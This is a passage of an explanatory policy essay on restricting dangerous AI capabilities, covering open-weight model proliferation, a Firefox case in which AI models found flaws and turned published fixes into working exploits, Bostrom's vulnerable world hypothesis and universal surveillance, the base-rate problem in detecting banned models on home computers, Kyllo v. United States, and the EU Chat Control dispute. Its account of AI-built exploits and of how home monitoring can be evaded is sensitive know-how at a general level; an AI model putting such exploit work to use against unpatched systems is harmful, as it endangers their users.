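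Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is infeasible because the knowledge is widespread, training costs are falling, and every capable country would have to cooperate. They add that keeping AI in a few hands makes society fragile, since one leak can defeat the policy. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences, so that the others still work when one fails. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can block a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

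This argument is strongest for harms that happen often and on a small scale. Email providers see millions of fraudulent messages and improve their filters with each wave. Nobody can improve defences against an engineered pandemic by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adjust. Toner, however, warns that even good use of the buffer may fail if several new dangers arrive within a few years.

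People who defend open models also argue that restrictions would take away their benefits. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that a closed model's owner would not allow, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let them study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Companies can adapt open models without depending on a competitor, and users can keep private data on their own machines. Özcan and colleagues cite figures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counted nearly 150,000 open projects on generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. GitHub also reported more contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of the economic benefits.

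Nearly all of these benefits come from models that nobody considers catastrophic, so restricting only the most dangerous models would sacrifice few of the benefits. However, it is hard to decide before release which models are the most dangerous. Open models that are good at hacking are also good at finding weaknesses to repair, and some of the people who most need that help cannot afford closed models or get access to them.

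### Firefox and the six-month buffer

Mozilla's work on its Firefox web browser shows how much defenders can do within the buffer. Early in 2026, researchers from Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in Firefox. In two weeks it found 22, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as severe. Mozilla then got access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and in April it fixed 423 security bugs. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

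Attackers can use the same kind of model to turn published fixes into attacks. A fix shows which part of the program was faulty, and an attacker can work backwards from it to find a way into computers that have not yet received the update. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, and the model built working attacks for eight of them without human help.

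An open-weight model could do similar work about half a year later. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Epoch AI also estimated that month that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. That time is shrinking from AISI's earlier estimate of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

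Mozilla used the buffer to repair hundreds of flaws before an open-weight model of this strength was available, so attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has updated. But the buffer did not help with flaws that Mozilla found later, because each fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. To reduce this danger, a software maker has to deliver each fix to users soon after publishing it, for as long as it supports the product.

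Firefox is also an easy case, because one organisation maintains it and most copies update themselves. For much other software, as the blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues, the hard part is to get the fixes installed. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable systems receive a fix every h months. After a buffer of B months, the share still vulnerable is

(1/2)^(B / h)

If half of the remaining outdated copies of a browser are updated every week, almost none are vulnerable after six months. If updating half of the equipment in hospitals or factories takes a year, 71% of it is still vulnerable after six months. Delaying the release of open-weight models by another year would halve that share, which is a good argument for Toner's modest delays, but 35% of the equipment would still be vulnerable.

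Biological defences take even longer to put in place. The new American policy on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after President Trump ordered the revision ("Synthetic DNA"). That is more than twice Epoch AI's longest estimate of how long models that run on a gaming graphics card take to match frontier models.

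## Surveillance of everyone: Bostrom's proposal and its limits

Time to prepare is useful only if a defence exists. If a weapon were cheap and nothing could protect people from it, governments would have to prevent every attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that this would require far more effective policing than any state has today, and some way to make every state adopt it.

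### If nuclear weapons had been easy

Bostrom starts from a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and making a bomb turned out to require scarce uranium or plutonium. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. The American government could have banned nuclear physics outside secure sites, but the physicists it shut out would have guessed the reason, and foreign scientists would have carried on. Supply controls would have failed too, because nearly every home contains the materials. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

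Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. In the present world, he says, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary widely.

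Bostrom assumes that people's motives vary enough that some would use a weapon of mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, so police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss at least eight.

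The danger depends on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make. Eight attackers with one small nuclear bomb each would cause terrible harm, but civilisation would survive, whereas the same number with a virus that could kill billions would probably end it. Suppose that a weapon takes five moderately skilled people a year to build. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape if it is a small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilisation to end within a few years if it is such a virus.

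Bostrom estimates that making people less violent, even enough to halve the apocalyptic residual, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number needed could be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the plausible answers span six orders of magnitude, the chance that halving brings the number of attackers below the number needed is 0.3 / 6, or 5%.

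### The "freedom tag"

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the recording and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

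Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He says falling prices for cameras, data and computing may soon make the system affordable, but he doesn't claim that it would cost $140 today. He adds that it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

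Checking the alarms could be a large part of the cost. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year, officers would have to review about 22 million recordings a day.

Bostrom's endorsements are narrower than this scenario, which readers can easily mistake for a recommendation. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could abuse it.

| Claim | Bostrom's position |
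|---|---|
| The vulnerable world hypothesis is true | An open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false |
| General protection would require very effective preventive policing and strong global governance | Endorses |
| This is a reason to strengthen both | Endorses, as one reason to weigh against others |
| Strengthening both would be desirable, all things considered | Takes no position |
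| Everyone should wear a monitoring device | Explores as an illustration |
| Biology needs tighter customer checks, background checks and tracking of key materials | Suggests as sensible first steps |

### Objections to watching everyone

A surveillance system that can stop any crime can also be used to stop any protest, because its cameras would record opposition meetings too. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder, but he accepts that the system could also help despots survive and allow an intolerant majority to impose its views.

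Bostrom's main reply is that designers could build limits into the system. Several independent bodies would have to consent before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. He leaves open how likely these limits are to work. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack. That second argument assumes that a crisis is coming, and if none comes, people will have accepted the risk of tyranny for nothing.

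Surveillance would take away some freedom even under an honest government. Bostrom concedes that people who are always on the record may become guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide. Surveillance might also radicalise some people, enlarging the group it is meant to stop. He replies that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions. That is plausible after a city has been destroyed, but much less so while the danger is hypothetical.

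Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery could spread online within hours, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that a state could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off. But he quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the wrong hands.

Other critics doubt the premise. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also fears that planning for very unlikely extremes will lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a trend, because a single discovery could suddenly give small groups the power to do enormous damage. But without a trend, it is harder to argue that the danger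 is close enough to justify surveillance of everyone. Bostrom says that the strength of his argument depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

The proposal also has to cover every country. If one release of a virus could kill billions, Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. He compares a state that refused them to protect privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He also wants strong global governance, because a state that watches all its citizens may still run a secret weapons programme.

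### What a home computer reveals

Surveillance of everyone would have to cover home computers, on which people can run and alter AI models without dealing with any company. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a proposed AI treaty, leave open whether anyone could monitor consumer devices. Their draft requires no approval for training below a certain size ("Hidden data centres under a proposed AI treaty"). A fast gaming card would take years to reach that size, so the draft leaves nearly everything a home user can do unsupervised.

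A government that wanted to supervise home users could look for signs in four places.

| Place | What an observer could see | What ordinary gaming looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Who bought a fast graphics card | The same purchase |
| Device | Programs, files and how hard the card is working | A card at full load for hours |
| Network | A download of tens of gigabytes, perhaps from a site that hosts models | Downloads of the same size or larger |
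| Electricity | Several hundred watts of steady use | The same use, usually for an evening |

Purchases reveal the least. A seller of explosives precursors can report a customer who has no plausible use for them ("Chemicals for drugs and bombs"), but anyone buying a graphics card can plausibly say it is for gaming. Shops sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and many people buy second-hand.

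Network traffic can reveal that someone has downloaded a model, but the model can then run offline. Someone can also copy it to another computer with a memory stick.

Electricity records would help only with long jobs. A top gaming card draws up to 575 watts, so running it nonstop uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day. That is more than a typical British household uses for everything else, but about the same as charging an electric car for an 80 km drive. Using a model for a few hours each evening leaves the same record as playing games. Rendering video and mining cryptocurrency look similar too.

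Software on the device would reveal the most. It could compare the computer's files with a list of banned models and recognise exact copies with very few errors. But the government would most want to detect altered models, and an altered model is a different file that wouldn't match the list. The software would then have to determine what the model is for, which is much harder. The load on the graphics card wouldn't show this, because many games also use the card's AI circuits to sharpen their pictures.

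Many players of online games already accept programs that search their computers for cheating software, because the game company can refuse to let them play otherwise. But a person who has downloaded a model can keep using it without anyone's permission, even after removing the monitoring program or disconnecting the computer.

Bostrom's tag would avoid some of these problems. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, since they could see everything people type and everything on their screens. But a program running unattended in the next room might still escape notice, so the state would need sensors in rooms as well as on people.

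### A hundred thousand innocent people

Suppose a government combines these signs into one test and applies it to 100 million home computers, each with a different owner, and 100 of those owners are breaking the law. The test detects 99% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, which is far more accurate than the evidence above supports.

The test flags 99 of the 100 violators. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,900 innocent owners, or about 100,000 people. If N people take the test, V of them are violators, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged person is a violator is

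V × d / (V × d + (N − V) × f)

Only about one in a thousand people flagged would be a violator, even though the test is very accurate, because innocent people outnumber violators by a million to one.

A second check on the flagged people changes the result greatly if its errors are independent of those in the first check. The table assumes that all checks are equally accurate.

| Checks | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a violator |
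|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three | 97 | Probably none | 99.9% |

It is hard to make the second test independent of the first. If the first test flags people because their cards run all night, a second test based on electricity bills will flag many of the same film-makers and hobbyists. If it repeats half of the first test's mistakes, 50,000 innocent people remain flagged, and only about one flagged person in 500 is a violator. A useful second check needs a different kind of evidence, such as a tip from someone who knows the suspect or an inspection of the computer.

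If each inspection takes four hours, visiting 100,000 homes would keep about 235 officers busy for a year. A government could afford that, but it would search a thousand homes for each violator it found. If the test ran every month and flagged different innocent people each time, officers would search the homes of 1.2 million of them within a year.

Each extra check also clears a few more violators by mistake. Three checks would miss three of the hundred violators, and the real number would be higher because violators would learn what the test detects.

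Bostrom expects that in the easy-nukes scenario, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The first test in the example falls far short of even that extreme standard, because it flags a thousand innocent people for every violator.

### Heat from a house in Oregon

Courts limit how a government may collect such evidence. In 1992 a federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers often use strong lamps, which give off a lot of heat. Agents in a car on the street pointed a thermal camera at the building and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

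In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search, so the agents needed a warrant to use the camera. The rule covers devices that the public does not generally use, when they reveal details of a home that officers could otherwise learn only by going inside. The government argued that the camera had recorded only heat on the outside walls. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that all details inside a home are private, and that such a camera might show when someone takes a bath. The dissenters thought that anyone may observe heat once it has left a house.

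Under this rule, American police could not drive through a town scanning houses for hot computers, though they can use thermal cameras with a warrant. The condition about public use may weaken the protection over time, because anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

Electricity records are a separate question, because the power company collects them anyway. In 2018 a federal appeals court relied on *Kyllo* to hold that the city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its smart meters recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city was collecting the data to run a power grid rather than to look for criminals, a justification that would not apply to a programme to find banned AI models.

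To get a warrant, American police need probable cause, meaning good reason to think they will find evidence of a crime. Courts have never defined probable cause as a specific percentage, but a one-in-a-thousand chance would almost certainly be too low. The 50% chance after a second check might be enough. But the police would need a lawful way to run the first check on 100 million people they don't suspect of anything.

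### Europe's dispute over private messages

The European Union has argued about a similar question since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". It would have made services scan private messages for abuse material, including messages with end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and the recipient can read those messages, so software would have to check them on the user's phone or computer before encrypting them. This method, called client-side scanning, is the closest existing proposal to monitoring AI models on home computers.

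A temporary law allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages if they chose to, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that scan messages. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that children would feel the consequences of the lapse from the first day.

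In July the European Parliament voted on whether to reject the renewal of a temporary law that lets online platforms detect child abuse material. Members favoured rejection by 314 to 276, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, but it needed an absolute majority of 360. Parliament secured an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, which also rules out client-side scanning. The renewed law will apply until 3 April 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*.

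Negotiators have not yet agreed on a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions recorded in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and adults who approach children for sex. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users, only for known images and only with prior approval, which netzpolitik.org says would come from a judge.

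In June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. On 1 December a leak showed that Ireland, which chairs the talks between governments, had proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. The German bar association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all, netzpolitik.org reported the next day. The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary law stays in force.

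Much of the argument is about false alarms. Scientists said in a September 2025 letter, which Muffett reproduces in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, that no filter could search the messages of hundreds of millions of people accurately enough. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries made a similar argument in December 2026. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection had answered an earlier letter by comparing scanning to speed cameras and airport scanners, which also make mistakes but which society keeps, with procedures to protect innocent people. The Centre added that companies had matched known images for years without the predicted flood of errors.

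Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different searches. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day. A filter that classifies new pictures as legal or illegal, with one error per thousand, would produce a million false alarms a day. A program that looks for copies of known illegal images, with one error per billion, would produce one a day.

The second check is a person who reviews the result. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* says that a person must confirm every suspected case before a company reports it, but Kosmo says that the explicit duty applies mainly to new images and to approaches to children. Many reports are still wrong when they reach the police. In *'Danger to Democracy'*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, cites an error rate of 48% from Germany's federal police for 2024. This presumably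 means that 48% of reports did not show a crime under German law. If so, a report was about as likely to be right as a flag that had passed two checks in the example above.

Europe still hasn't agreed to let software search people's devices for known images of child abuse, even though almost everyone condemns the abuse and companies can recognise the images reliably. A search for altered AI models would have less public support and be less reliable. Other governments have made different choices. China already requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities decrypt messages, and India can order large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, but only for serious offences. Unless every government agreed to search home computers, someone in a country that refused could alter a banned model and send it to people everywhere else.
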